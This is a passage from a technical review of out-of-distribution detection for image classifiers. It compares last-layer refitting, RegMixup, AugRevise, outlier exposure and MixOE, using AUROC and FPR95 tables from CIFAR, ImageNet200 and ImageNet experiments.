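Xiong and colleagues refitted seven more torchvision networks. These are the averages over near-OOD and far-OOD with MLS:

| Network | AUROC, v2 → refitted | AUROC, v1 | FPR95, v2 → refitted | FPR95, v1 | Accuracy, v2 → refitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNeXt50 | 75.7 → 84.5 | 83.9 | 83.6 → 60.0 | 54.2 | 81.22 → 80.92 |
| WideResNet50 | 67.4 → 80.3 | 83.9 | 89.7 → 74.3 | 54.6 | 81.64 → 81.45 |
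| RegNet | 75.3 → 82.3 | 83.4 | 90.3 → 75.3 | 58.0 | 82.96 → 82.86 |
| MobileNetV2 | 77.3 → 79.5 | 80.3 | 68.6 → 63.1 | 55.8 | 72.22 → 70.24 |
| ConvNeXt | 80.5 → 84.1 | – | 64.0 → 56.4 | – | 83.59 → 82.98 |
| Swin-T | 80.2 → 86.0 | – | 74.3 → 53.4 | – | 81.59 → 81.30 |
| ViT-B/16 | 75.9 → 85.9 | – | 85.7 → 50.1 | – | 81.14 → 81.00 |

Refitting helped every network, but FPR95 stayed higher than v1's wherever a v1 network was available. The gap runs from 6 points for ResNeXt50 to 20 for WideResNet50. MobileNetV2 is a poor candidate for refitting because it lost 2 points of accuracy and ended up below v1's 71.91%.

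The two transformers, Swin-T and ViT-B/16, benefited most from refitting, which makes a KNN search largely unnecessary for them. On far-OOD images, refitted MLS had an FPR95 of 30% on ViT-B/16 and 38% on Swin-T, close to KNN's 32% and 34%. On near-OOD images, its AUROC was higher than KNN's by 6 points on ViT-B/16 and 9 on Swin-T.

In a preliminary test on a ResNet50 from timm, another library of image models, refitting raised AUROC from 82.43 to 88.14 for MLS and from 81.81 to 89.60 for energy. The supplement gives no accuracy or FPR95 for this network.

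### How much of the damage from mixing is repairable

The torchvision networks differ from plain training in many ways. For a narrower test, Xiong and colleagues refitted ResNet18 networks whose recipe added only Mixup and CutMix to plain training. Averaged over near-OOD and far-OOD, the results (AUROC / FPR95) were:

| Training set | Plain training, MLS | Mixing, MLS | Mixing, refitted MLS | Mixing, KNN |
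|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89.3 / 51.5 | 86.6 / 67.2 | 91.1 / 41.1 | 93.0 / 27.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.4 / 56.1 | 75.1 / 75.9 | 79.1 / 63.4 | 81.0 / 56.6 |
| ImageNet200 | 87.0 / 46.9 | 85.1 / 54.7 | 85.8 / 52.2 | 85.6 / 47.8 |

On ImageNet200, refitting recovered 0.7 of the 1.9 points of AUROC that mixing had cost. Label smoothing left a similar gap there, with an AUROC of 84.0 before refitting and 84.9 after. The supplement says that refitted networks remain worse than plain training on all three datasets. This is true of CIFAR-100 and ImageNet200, but the CIFAR-10 results contradict it. There, both the mixing and the label-smoothing networks overtook plain training after refitting. (The CIFAR-10 figures above correct for the swapped table rows mentioned earlier.)

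KNN had the lowest FPR95 of the three options for the mixing networks on every dataset, and it required no refitting.

As a control, Xiong and colleagues also refitted the plainly trained networks. Their average AUROC fell by 0.3 points on ImageNet200 and rose by 0.4 on CIFAR-10. Extra training of the last layer therefore explains little of the gain on CIFAR, where the networks trained with mixing improved by 4 points or more.

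None of these tests involved refitting a network trained with Mixup alone. On ImageNet200, mild Mixup without CutMix had lowered MLS performance by only half a point, so there may be little to repair in such a network.

### Why damage in the features remains

Soft labels mainly restrain the logits, but they also affect the features during training. AugDelete leaves those features unchanged, so it can only change how the last layer uses them. For example, suppose a photograph of a cat has the features (4, 2) and a photograph of an unknown animal has (4, 0). If the old layer gives the cat class the weights (1, 0), both images get a cat logit of 4. If the second feature helps tell cats from dogs, refitting might raise its weight to 0.5. The cat's logit then rises to 5, while the unknown animal's stays at 4.

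But if Mixup training has left both photographs with the features (4, 2), any last layer will give them the same logits. Refitting also uses no OOD images, so it won't make use of a feature that separates unknown animals from known ones unless that feature also helps classify the known ones.

Krumpl and colleagues report that Mixup, CutMix and the torchvision v2 recipe compress the feature space and make the features sparser. The same recipes narrow the range of the largest logits, so the largest logits of ID and OOD inputs overlap more.

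Retraining the whole network without augmentation for 15 epochs lets the features change too. On ResNet50-v2, this lowered far-OOD FPR95 to 45.45%, compared with 56.18% for refitting the last layer alone, but accuracy fell by another 0.2 points. Xiong and colleagues describe the gains from retraining the whole network as marginal at best, which fits the AUROC figures better than this 11-point drop in FPR95. On Swin-T, however, retraining the whole network was worse than refitting by every measure, with a far-OOD FPR95 of 51.26% compared with 37.79%. Retraining the whole network is worth trying on a convolutional network if enough compute is available, but not as a default.

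It is unclear why NNGuide does so much worse after refitting, with an average AUROC of 77.54 compared with 86.68 on v1. Xiong and colleagues blame the network's features, but NNGuide combines energy with feature similarity, and both energy and KNN are within a point of their v1 values on the refitted network.

### When to refit and how to check the result

Refitting makes sense when a system must keep a fast logit score, or when near-OOD inputs are the main concern. It is also the better method to try first on a vision transformer. For a convolutional network that mainly meets far-OOD inputs, KNN is the safer choice if its storage needs and search time are acceptable. KNN is also the fallback when the training images are available without their labels.

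Krumpl and colleagues likewise advise using distances or feature statistics on heavily regularised networks. Besides KNN, they suggest RMDS, a variant of the Mahalanobis score, and GRAM, which compares feature statistics from several layers. They also found fDBD fairly stable, losing about 2 points on average compared with the original ResNet-50. This is another reason to doubt fDBD's collapse in Choi and colleagues' comparison, although most of the 56 networks did not use Mixup.

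KNN scores are a quick check on the refit. They should be identical before and after, because KNN uses only the features, which the refit should not change. If the scores differ, the feature extractor was probably not fully frozen. A common cause is leaving batch normalisation in training mode, which lets its running averages change even when the weights don't.

Refitting changes the size of the logits, so the old threshold for any logit score no longer works. A new threshold should be set on held-out ID images. Refitting raises the correct logits on the images it trains on, so a threshold set on those images would probably be too high and reject too many ID images. NNGuide also needs new energy scores for its stored training images, and anyone who reads the softmax output as a probability should fit a new temperature.

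The deciding comparison is between refitted MLS or MSP and KNN, with FPR95 reported separately for near-OOD and far-OOD images. Average AUROC would have made the repair of ResNet50-v2 look complete. If neither option meets the required FPR95 and accuracy, the remaining option is to retrain the network with a recipe that also protects the features.

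## Retraining with both clean and mixed images: RegMixup and AugRevise

Refitting the last layer doesn't change the features the network learned during Mixup training. To change them, an engineer has to train the whole network with a different loss. RegMixup, by Pinto and colleagues, trains on mixtures and on unmixed ("clean") images at the same time. AugRevise, by Xiong and colleagues, adds a loss term that separates the scores of clean images from those of mixtures.

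RegMixup raised accuracy in every test and avoided most of the harm that Mixup does to detection. It detects OOD inputs better than plain training for some combinations of dataset and detection score, but not others. AugRevise did better than RegMixup, but its results appear to come only from the group that proposed it.

### The RegMixup loss

RegMixup computes the usual cross-entropy (CE) twice, once on a clean image x_i and once on a mixture x̃_i, and adds the two:

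$$L_{\text{RegMixup}} = \text{CE}\bigl(p(x_i),\, y_i\bigr) + \eta\, \text{CE}\bigl(p(\tilde{x}_i),\, \tilde{y}_i\bigr).$$

The constant η sets the weight of the mixture. With η = 0 this is plain training, and as η grows it approaches Mixup. Pinto and colleagues use η = 1. One training step works as follows:

1. Take a batch of training images and draw a single λ from Beta(α, α) for the whole batch.
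2. Pair each image with another one from the batch, chosen at random, and mix the images and their labels with that λ.
3. Run the clean batch and the mixed batch through the network, add the two losses, and update the weights once.

The two terms need not conflict, because a network can usually distinguish blended images from clean ones. Suppose it assigns a probability of 98% to cat for a clean cat image, and 49% each to cat and dog for a half-and-half blend of the two. Its total loss is 0.02 + 0.71 = 0.73, close to the minimum of 0.69.

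Each step processes two batches, so training is slower. Pinto and colleagues report that RegMixup takes about 1.5 times as long as plain training and Mixup about 1.2 times. All three networks run at the same speed after training.

### Why tuning chooses stronger mixing

For Mixup, tuning by validation accuracy gave α = 0.3 on CIFAR and 0.1 on ImageNet. For RegMixup, it gave α = 20 on CIFAR-10 and α = 10 on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. At α = 20, about 80% of the mixing weights lie between 0.4 and 0.6, so most mixtures are nearly even blends.

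The validation accuracies on CIFAR-100 show the difference (RegMixup with η = 1):

| α | WideResNet, Mixup | WideResNet, RegMixup | ResNet-50, Mixup | ResNet-50, RegMixup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 81.04 | 80.86 | 79.60 | 79.84 |
| 0.3 | 81.06 | 81.82 | 80.31 | 79.74 |
| 1 | 80.66 | 81.72 | 78.79 | 79.88 |
| 10 | 79.24 | 82.51 | 75.76 | 80.65 |
| 20 | 78.40 | 82.27 | 75.56 | 80.18 |

With a large α, Mixup trains a network almost entirely on even blends, but the network is then tested on single photographs. RegMixup's clean term removes this mismatch, so strong blends no longer lower accuracy. The mismatch seems to matter more when there are many classes. Raising α from its best value to 20 lowered Mixup's accuracy by 5.6 points on ImageNet but by only about half a point for the WideResNet on CIFAR-10.

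On CIFAR-100, the WideResNet at α = 10 had an accuracy of 80.98% with η = 0.1, 82.51% with η = 1 and 80.60% with η = 2, so Pinto and colleagues' claim that performance varies little with η is not quite true there. A value of 1 is a reasonable default, but anyone who changes it should check accuracy again.

They tuned for accuracy and used no OOD images, reasoning that such images should be unknown at that stage. Any improvement in detection is therefore a by-product.

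### Entropy on clean images and on blends

Pinto and colleagues repeated their heat-map experiment on blended CIFAR-10 images using a network trained with RegMixup. Entropy was very low when λ was close to 0 or 1 and high everywhere in between. They describe this as an entropy barrier between familiar and unfamiliar inputs, although the map covers only clean and blended training images.

The fitted temperatures also suggest that RegMixup networks remain confident on clean images. They ranged from 1.12 to 1.31 across the five RegMixup networks, so all five were still slightly overconfident, whereas Mixup had left both CIFAR-10 networks underconfident.

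The entropy barrier is lower than it could be, because an even blend's label has an entropy of only ln 2 (0.69), compared with ln 10 (2.30) for a uniform label over ten classes. Pinto and colleagues describe the mixture term as maximising a "soft proxy to entropy", but this applies only to the two classes in the blend. If a network spread its probability evenly over all ten classes, its loss on the blend would be 2.30, and training would push the probability back towards those two classes. Methods that train on collected outliers often use uniform labels instead.

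### Results on CIFAR and ImageNet-O

In Pinto and colleagues' own tests, RegMixup had a higher AUROC than plain training in all thirteen comparisons. The CIFAR results, with plain training first, were:

| Network and training set | Other CIFAR set | SVHN | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 88.61 → 89.63 | 96.00 → 96.72 | 86.44 → 90.19 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 88.61 → 89.63 | 93.20 → 95.39 | 87.82 → 90.04 |
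| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 81.06 → 81.27 | 79.68 → 89.32 | 80.99 → 83.13 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 79.33 → 79.44 | 82.45 → 88.66 | 79.89 → 82.56 |

On ImageNet-O, AUROC rose from 55.97 to 57.05, which is still close to chance.

The gains were smallest on the other CIFAR dataset, whose images look most like the training data. Networks trained on CIFAR-100 gained only 0.1 to 0.2 points, which is too small to be meaningful without error bars. The two networks trained on CIFAR-10 have identical figures in that column, both before and after, which could be a coincidence but may be a copying error.

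RegMixup's advantage over Mixup was larger, between 1.5 and 11.8 points. For the WideResNet trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on SVHN, AUROC was 96.72 with RegMixup and 87.53 with Mixup. RegMixup also had higher classification accuracy than Mixup in all five cases. For that WideResNet, accuracy was 97.46% with RegMixup and 97.01% with Mixup.

Pinto and colleagues also say that RegMixup beats a deep ensemble of five networks in most cases, but for detection on CIFAR, the ensemble had the higher AUROC in eight of twelve comparisons. The ensemble needs five times the computing, both in training and in use.

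### Adding a clean loss to CutMix

If clean images were all that Mixup lacked, adding them should help CutMix too. Pinto and colleagues tested this with RegCutMix, which replaces the mixture in the RegMixup loss with a CutMix image. The arrows run from CutMix alone to RegCutMix:

| Network and training set | Other CIFAR set | SVHN | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 88.65 → 89.24 | 92.25 → 89.47 | 91.70 → 91.68 |
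| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 85.88 → 85.10 | 83.03 → 84.76 | 87.43 → 87.36 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 79.06 → 80.99 | 85.22 → 84.42 | 81.07 → 81.85 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 77.78 → 77.56 | 85.39 → 80.52 | 80.33 → 79.18 |

AUROC fell in eight of the twelve comparisons, though two of those drops were below 0.1 points. RegCutMix also did worse than plain training in eight of them. This may be because CutMix already shows the network unblended pixels, since each part of the image comes from a single photograph. A clean term would then add less than it does for Mixup, but the experiment doesn't test this.

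When training picked Mixup or CutMix at random at each step, adding a loss on clean images to both methods had equally uneven effects. It raised AUROC on SVHN from 83.46 to 94.18 for the WideResNet trained on CIFAR-10, but lowered AUROC from 93.39 to 87.21 for the ResNet-50 trained on the same images. RegMixup without CutMix is the safer choice, because it had a higher AUROC than CutMix alone in eleven of twelve comparisons.

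### Independent tests of RegMixup

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, tested RegMixup on ImageNet and ImageNet200. They used MSP, ASH and ReAct, a method that caps unusually large feature values before computing an energy score. Xiong and colleagues re-tested it with the maximum logit score (MLS). The table compares RegMixup with plain training under the same score:

| Training set | Score | Plain, AUROC near / far | RegMixup, AUROC near / far |
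|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | MLS | 87.52 / 91.10 | 89.19 / 93.18 |
| CIFAR-10 | MSP | 88.03 / 90.73 | 87.47 / 90.25 |
| CIFAR-100 | MLS | 81.05 / 79.67 | 82.22 / 82.40 |
| CIFAR-100 | MSP | 80.27 / 77.76 | 80.83 / 79.04 |
| ImageNet200 | MLS | 82.90 / 91.11 | 82.85 / 91.10 |
| ImageNet200 | MSP | 83.34 / 90.13 | 84.13 / 90.81 |
| ImageNet200 | ASH | 82.38 / 93.90 | 79.38 / 92.74 |
| ImageNet | MSP | 76.02 / 85.23 | 77.04 / 86.31 |
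| ImageNet | ReAct | 77.38 / 93.67 | 77.68 / 92.45 |
| ImageNet | ASH | 78.17 / 95.74 | 78.45 / 95.35 |

The RegMixup figures for MSP on CIFAR come from a comparison table in Xiong and colleagues' supplement. They are probably also OpenOOD results, because the table's ImageNet entries match the published benchmark.

With MLS on ImageNet200, plain training and RegMixup had nearly the same average AUROC (87.00 and 86.97). Xiong and colleagues conclude that RegMixup improves on Mixup but doesn't outperform plain training. But in their own CIFAR results, RegMixup did outperform plain training, by about 2 points.

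On ImageNet200, RegMixup scored 0.8 near-OOD points higher than plain training with MSP and 3.0 points lower with ASH. With MLS, the two tied. Both differences look real, because the standard deviation over three runs of plain training was below 0.1 points for MSP and below 0.3 for ASH. The loss with ASH is an exception to Zhang and colleagues' general finding that data augmentation helps more when combined with a strong detection score.

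Higher accuracy explains a little of the MSP gain. Krumpl and colleagues found that, across their 56 ImageNet networks, MSP averaged an AUROC of 90.72 when they counted only correctly classified ID images and 67.70 when they counted only misclassified ones. Overall AUROC is the average of these two, weighted by accuracy. If the same gap applied on ImageNet200, RegMixup's extra 0.9 points of accuracy would account for about 0.009 × 23 = 0.2 points of the average 0.7-point gain in AUROC.

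The same study included RegMixup among its 56 networks. The match between training recipe and detection score accounted for 21% of the variation in AUROC, far more than either the recipe or the score alone. A good result for RegMixup with one score is therefore weak evidence that it will do well with another.

RegMixup may also do worse at the usual threshold even when its AUROC is higher. Xiong and colleagues' supplement lists such a case for near-OOD images from ImageNet200, where RegMixup with MSP had an FPR95 of 68.92%, compared with 54.83% for plain training. On far-OOD images, FPR95 improved from 35.43% to 30.31%. The near-OOD figure is surprising and needs checking, but it is still a reason to measure FPR95 before adopting RegMixup.

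Extra computation probably doesn't explain RegMixup's detection results. When Xiong and colleagues extended plain training on ImageNet200 from 100 to 200 epochs, average AUROC with MLS stayed at 87.0. Accuracy did rise by 0.6 points, about half of RegMixup's gain in their test.

AugMix, another alternative, combines several altered versions of one image and keeps that image's label, so it doesn't soften labels. With ASH on ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues measured near-OOD and far-OOD AUROCs of 82.16 and 96.05 for AugMix, compared with 78.45 and 95.35 for RegMixup. AugMix also had the higher accuracy, 77.63% against 76.68%. Their RegMixup network was a full percentage point less accurate than the one Pinto and colleagues report, so these results may understate how well RegMixup can perform.

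### The danger of carrying over α

Someone who replaces Mixup with RegMixup might keep the old value of α. On ImageNet200 that would have been a costly mistake. Xiong and colleagues varied α for both methods and measured average AUROC with MLS:

| α | Mixup, AUROC | Mixup, accuracy | RegMixup, AUROC | RegMixup, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 86.5 | 87.1 | 81.5 | 87.0 |
| 1 | 84.7 | 86.3 | 82.1 | 87.2 |
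| 10 | 81.8 | 82.0 | 87.0 | 87.6 |

Stronger mixing made detection worse with Mixup and better with RegMixup. RegMixup's low AUROC at α = 0.2 is hard to explain. Most mixed images are almost clean at that setting, so its AUROC should fall between those of plain training (87.0) and Mixup (86.5). If the paper's RegMixup included CutMix, as its "mixup" often does, that might explain part of the drop, but even CutMix alone reached 83.9 at that α.

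RegMixup's accuracy changed by less than 0.6 points over this range, while its AUROC changed by 5.5. Tuning α for accuracy would have found the right value here, but by a margin so small that random variation could hide it. It is safer to start at α = 10 and measure detection directly.

### How AugRevise separates clean and mixed images

Xiong and colleagues found that RegMixup doesn't ensure that clean images have higher scores than mixtures. Since even blends score much like OOD images, they expected that separating clean images from blends would also separate them from OOD images. AugRevise makes three changes to the v2 recipe:

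1. It replaces the Mixup loss with the RegMixup loss plus a separation loss.
2. It removes label smoothing but keeps random erasing and TrivialAugment (the random colour and geometric changes).
3. After training, it refits the last layer with AugDelete.

The separation loss compares the summed exponentials of the logits for a clean image, z, and its mixture, z̃. Let θ again be the larger of λ and 1 − λ. Then

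$$L_{\text{sep}} = -(1-P_\lambda)\log(1-P_v) - P_\lambda \log P_v,$$

$$P_v = \frac{\sum_k e^{\tilde z_k}}{\sum_k e^{z_k} + \sum_k e^{\tilde z_k}}, \qquad P_\lambda = \frac{\theta}{1+\theta}.$$

P_v is the mixture's share of the combined sum, and P_λ is the target for that share. The loss is smallest when the two are equal, which happens when

$$S_{\text{energy}}(x) - S_{\text{energy}}(\tilde x) = \log\frac{1}{\theta}.$$

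For an even blend, θ is 0.5 and the target share is 0.5/1.5 = 1/3. The clean image's summed exponentials should then be twice the blend's, so its energy score should be higher by ln 2, or about 0.69. When one image has 90% of the weight, the required difference is 0.11.

Xiong and colleagues describe the loss differently. They say it makes the ratio of the two maximum logits equal to 1/θ, so a clean image with a top logit of 10 would require a top logit of 5 for the even blend. The formula doesn't do this. It fixes the ratio of the summed exponentials, and it penalises a much larger gap:

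| Energy score, clean image | Energy score, even blend | P_v | Separation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 9.31 | 0.33 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.007 | 1.67 |

If the blend's energy score were 5, this loss would push it back up.

The gap in MLS can be larger than the gap in energy, because MLS equals the energy score plus the logarithm of MSP. If the network's confidence is close to 1 on the clean image and 0.5 on the blend, the blend's MLS is lower by another ln 2, for a total difference of 1.39. When the logits are around 10, this difference is still far from a factor of two.

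A small gap may be enough to put the scores in the right order. The separation loss need not interfere with classification, because lowering all of a mixed image's logits by the same amount reduces its energy score without changing its cross-entropy. Xiong and colleagues found that clean and mixed images were easier to tell apart than with RegMixup, while mixed and OOD images were harder to tell apart.

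### What the separation loss adds

To isolate the new loss, Xiong and colleagues added it to a network trained without random erasing or TrivialAugment. These are the averages over near-OOD and far-OOD with MLS (AUROC / FPR95):

| Training set | Plain training | RegMixup | RegMixup with separation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89.3 / 51.5 | 91.2 / 43.4 | 92.4 / 35.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.4 / 56.1 | 82.3 / 55.7 | 84.3 / 48.7 |
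| ImageNet200 | 87.0 / 46.9 | 87.0 / 48.0 | 87.7 / 42.1 |

The new loss helped on all three datasets, and FPR95 improved more than AUROC. On ImageNet200, average AUROC rose from 86.97 to 87.72, but accuracy fell from 87.58% to 87.28%. The choice of α mattered much less than with RegMixup: AUROC stayed between 87.3 and 87.7 for α from 0.2 to 10.

The paper doesn't say whether these networks had a final refit, so the refit could be responsible for some of the gain. Refitting a network trained with Mixup and CutMix had raised AUROC on ImageNet200 by 0.7 points, about the same as the advantage over RegMixup here, but had lowered FPR95 by only 2.5 points, compared with 5.9 here.

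### Results of the full recipe by score

The full AugRevise recipe improved average AUROC with every score that Xiong and colleagues tested. Arrows run from plain training to AugRevise:

| Score | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet200 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLS | 89.3 → 94.0 | 80.4 → 83.7 | 87.0 → 87.9 | 83.0 → 84.8 |
| Energy | 89.4 → 94.2 | 80.3 → 84.1 | 86.7 → 87.8 | 82.7 → 84.8 |
| MSP | 89.4 → 93.5 | 79.0 → 82.5 | 86.7 → 87.9 | 80.6 → 84.8 |
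| KNN | 91.8 → 95.0 | 81.3 → 83.9 | 86.5 → 87.0 | 80.6 → 82.6 |
| NNGuide | 85.2 → 94.2 | 80.8 → 84.5 | 87.8 → 89.3 | 86.7 → 87.2 |

Accuracy also rose, by 1.7 points on CIFAR-10, 4.8 on CIFAR-100, 1.3 on ImageNet200 and 1.5 on ImageNet. Near-OOD AUROC fell slightly for KNN on ImageNet200, and far-OOD AUROC fell from 94.56 to 93.44 for NNGuide on ImageNet, but these small losses are not visible in the averages.

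TrivialAugment accounts for most of AugRevise's gain with MLS on CIFAR-10. Adding TrivialAugment alone to plain training raised near-OOD AUROC from 87.52 to 92.15 and far-OOD AUROC from 91.10 to 95.28, while AugRevise reached 92.78 and 95.28. TrivialAugment doesn't explain the gains on ImageNet200, where it slightly lowered average AUROC. A fair baseline for AugRevise would therefore be plain training with TrivialAugment.

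Xiong and colleagues removed label smoothing from AugRevise, and when they put it back on ImageNet200, average AUROC fell from 87.88 to 87.17 and accuracy from 87.67% to 87.33%.

Their main comparison with other methods uses different scores for different methods. On ImageNet200, it lists RegMixup only with MSP, at 87.47, but lists AugRevise with four scores, the best being NNGuide at 89.31. AugRevise therefore appears to lead by 1.8 points, but the lead is 0.4 when both use MSP. Plain training with NNGuide reaches 87.83, so changing the score is enough to exceed RegMixup's listed result.

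With CIFAR-10, T2FNorm and LogitNorm detected far-OOD images better than AugRevise. T2FNorm, which normalises the features during training, reached an AUROC of 96.98, and LogitNorm, which normalises the logits, reached 96.74. AugRevise's highest was 96.22, but both methods were at least 2 points less accurate than AugRevise.

### Fine-tuning an existing network

AugRevise can also start from a trained network. Xiong and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet50-v2 with it for 10 epochs and compared the result with training from scratch. These results use MLS:

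| Network | Accuracy | AUROC near / far | FPR95 near / far |
|---|---|---|---|
| v1 | 76.18 | 76.46 / 89.58 | 67.84 / 38.20 |
| v2 | 80.92 | 69.20 / 76.47 | 86.00 / 83.49 |
| v2, last layer refitted | 80.31 | 78.69 / 87.47 | 70.05 / 56.18 |
| v2, 10 epochs of AugRevise | 79.86 | 79.33 / 89.88 | 66.17 / 41.85 |
| AugRevise from scratch, 100 epochs | 77.70 | 79.23 / 90.30 | 62.37 / 35.74 |

Fine-tuning gave almost the same AUROC as training from scratch and kept 2.2 more points of accuracy, but its FPR95 was higher. Compared with refitting only the last layer, it lowered far-OOD FPR95 from 56% to 42%, while accuracy fell by about half a point. Much of the improvement in FPR95 comes from letting the features change, since fine-tuning the whole network without augmentation also lowered it to 45%.

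The network trained from scratch was less accurate probably because it trained for only 100 epochs, compared with 600 for v2. On ImageNet200, AugRevise combined with the longer v2 recipe matched v2's accuracy (88.14% against 88.08%) and raised average AUROC from 82.0 to 88.3. Nobody has reported a 600-epoch AugRevise network on ImageNet, so it is unknown whether the same holds there.

Ten epochs of AugRevise is a sensible next step for someone who already has a v2 network, needs a logit score, and finds that FPR95 is still too high after refitting. If far-OOD inputs are the only concern, KNN on the original v2 network still has a lower FPR95 and loses no accuracy. For a new network, RegMixup is simpler to add to existing code, and the separation loss takes only a few more lines because it uses logits that RegMixup has already computed.

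## Mixing training images with collected outliers

Mixup, RegMixup and AugRevise train only on images of known classes. Outlier exposure also trains the network to be unsure about images collected from outside those classes. MixOE does the same, but first blends each collected image with a known one. MixOE improved near-OOD detection in a test where outlier exposure did not. However, running ordinary Mixup and outlier exposure side by side made detection worse than plain training.

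### Outlier exposure

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, add a second term to the cross-entropy (CE) loss. The first term trains the network on a labelled ID image x as usual. The second uses an auxiliary outlier x_out, an image from outside the training classes, and its target is an equal probability for each of the K known classes:

$$L_{\text{OE}} = \text{CE}\bigl(p(x),\, y\bigr) + \eta\,\text{CE}\bigl(p(x_{\text{out}}),\, u\bigr), \qquad u = \Bigl(\tfrac{1}{K}, \dots, \tfrac{1}{K}\Bigr).$$

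With ten classes, the outlier's loss is smallest, at 2.30, when the network gives each class a 10% probability. If the network gives "cat" 98% and divides the rest evenly among the other classes, the loss is 5.50.

The outliers need no labels, and the method can start from a trained network. In most of their image experiments, Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned for ten epochs with η = 0.5. On CIFAR-10, fine-tuning raised the classification error only from 5.16% to 5.27%. Training from scratch with outliers took longer but lowered the error to 4.26% and improved detection further.

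These are some of their AUROC figures with MSP, before and after fine-tuning:

| Training set | Auxiliary outliers | OOD test set | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 80 Million Tiny Images | SVHN | 91.8 → 98.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 80 Million Tiny Images | CIFAR-100 | 87.9 → 93.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 80 Million Tiny Images | SVHN | 71.4 → 86.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 80 Million Tiny Images | CIFAR-10 | 75.4 → 75.7 |
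| Tiny ImageNet | ImageNet-22K | Other ImageNet classes | 72.8 → 97.9 |
| Places365 | ImageNet-22K | ImageNet | 63.0 → 86.5 |
| Places365 | ImageNet-22K | 69 unseen kinds of scene | 61.5 → 63.1 |

80 Million Tiny Images is a collection of small pictures from the web. ImageNet-22K covers about 22,000 classes, and the researchers removed the images that are also in the standard 1,000-class ImageNet.

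Outlier exposure seems to help detect near-OOD images only when the collected outliers resemble them. It gained almost nothing when a network trained on CIFAR-100 was tested on CIFAR-10 images, or when a network trained on scenes was tested on new kinds of scene. The scene network's outliers mostly showed objects. The gain was 25 points when a network trained on Tiny ImageNet was tested on other ImageNet classes, with outliers from the same large collection as the test images. Those classes are also close to the training classes, so closeness doesn't fully explain the small gains in the other experiments.

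Hendrycks and colleagues' FPR95 figures measure the share of ID images rejected at a threshold that catches 95% of OOD images, so they are not comparable with the other FPR95 figures given here. AUROC is the same under either convention.

Besides MSP, they tested a score that matches the training target more closely, the cross-entropy between the uniform distribution and the network's output:

$$S_{u}(x) = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_k = S_{\text{energy}}(x) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} z_k.$$

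In the second form, this score is the energy score minus the average logit. Its average AUROC was higher than MSP's by 0.1 points on CIFAR-10, 0.6 on CIFAR-100, 3.3 on Tiny ImageNet and 2.0 on Places365. The paper also reports improving a detector that has its own confidence output, but for classifiers it did not test MLS, the energy score itself or feature-based scores.

### How MixOE builds its examples

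Zhang and colleagues, who proposed MixOE, suspected that outlier exposure fails on near-OOD images because the collected outliers leave a gap around the known classes. To check this, they projected the features of a network trained in the standard way into two dimensions. The collected outliers surrounded the far-OOD images, but many near-OOD images lay in areas without outliers, close to or inside the clusters of known classes.

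MixOE fills the gap with blends of an ID image and an outlier. The label changes in the same proportion, from the one-hot label to the uniform distribution:

$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x_{\text{in}} + (1-\lambda)x_{\text{out}}, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_{\text{in}} + (1-\lambda)u.$$

At λ = 0.6 with ten classes, the true class gets 0.6 + 0.4/10 = 0.64 and each of the other nine gets 0.4/10 = 0.04. In Mixup, the second image also has a known class, so its label names that class instead. The following targets are for a cat image mixed with an outlier (MixOE) or with a dog image (Mixup):

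| λ | Mixup target | MixOE target |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | cat 1 | cat 1 |
| 0.6 | cat 0.6, dog 0.4 | cat 0.64, each other class 0.04 |
| 0.2 | cat 0.2, dog 0.8 | cat 0.28, each other class 0.08 |
| 0 | dog 1 | each class 0.1 |

As λ falls, MixOE's target becomes steadily less certain. Mixup's target is least certain at λ = 0.5, where each of the two classes still has 50%, and then becomes more certain again. Zhang and colleagues say this is why mixing ID images alone rarely helped with far-OOD inputs in their tests.

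The full loss adds the blend to the usual loss on a clean image:

$$L_{\text{MixOE}} = \text{CE}\bigl(p(x_{\text{in}}),\, y_{\text{in}}\bigr) + \eta\,\text{CE}\bigl(p(\tilde{x}),\, \tilde{y}\bigr).$$

With λ fixed at 0, this is outlier exposure. A second version of MixOE uses cut-and-paste instead of averaging, as CutMix does.

Zhang and colleagues tuned η on validation images and chose 5 for both versions on all four datasets. That is ten times the weight Hendrycks and colleagues used for outlier exposure. It was also the largest value Zhang and colleagues tried, so a higher weight might work better. For the averaging version, they also tuned α and chose 1.

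### Results on aircraft, cars, butterflies and birds

Zhang and colleagues used the same four collections and the same kinds of near-OOD and far-OOD images as in their test of mixing ID images alone. They randomly split each collection into known and held-out classes three times. The bird collection, for example, had 200 known classes and 55 held-out ones.

The researchers fine-tuned ResNet-50 networks for ten epochs with each outlier method. The auxiliary outliers came from WebVision, a collection of web photographs found by searching for ImageNet's class names.

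The baselines included MSP, ODIN and the energy score on the plain network, as well as a network that also learned to predict how an image had been rotated. Three more used outliers: outlier exposure, a version that trains on the hardest outliers, and EnergyOE, which raises the energy scores of ID images and lowers those of outliers.

The table shows FPR95 on near-OOD / far-OOD images, averaged over the three splits. EnergyOE uses the energy score and the other columns use MSP:

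| Known classes | Plain training | Outlier exposure | EnergyOE | MixOE, averaging | MixOE, cut-and-paste |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 78.6 / 28.8 | 79.9 / 1.2 | 77.6 / 0.3 | 72.5 / 8.8 | 70.5 / 0.7 |
| Cars | 43.9 / 12.6 | 47.5 / 0.1 | 53.8 / 0.0 | 37.0 / 0.4 | 31.1 / 0.1 |
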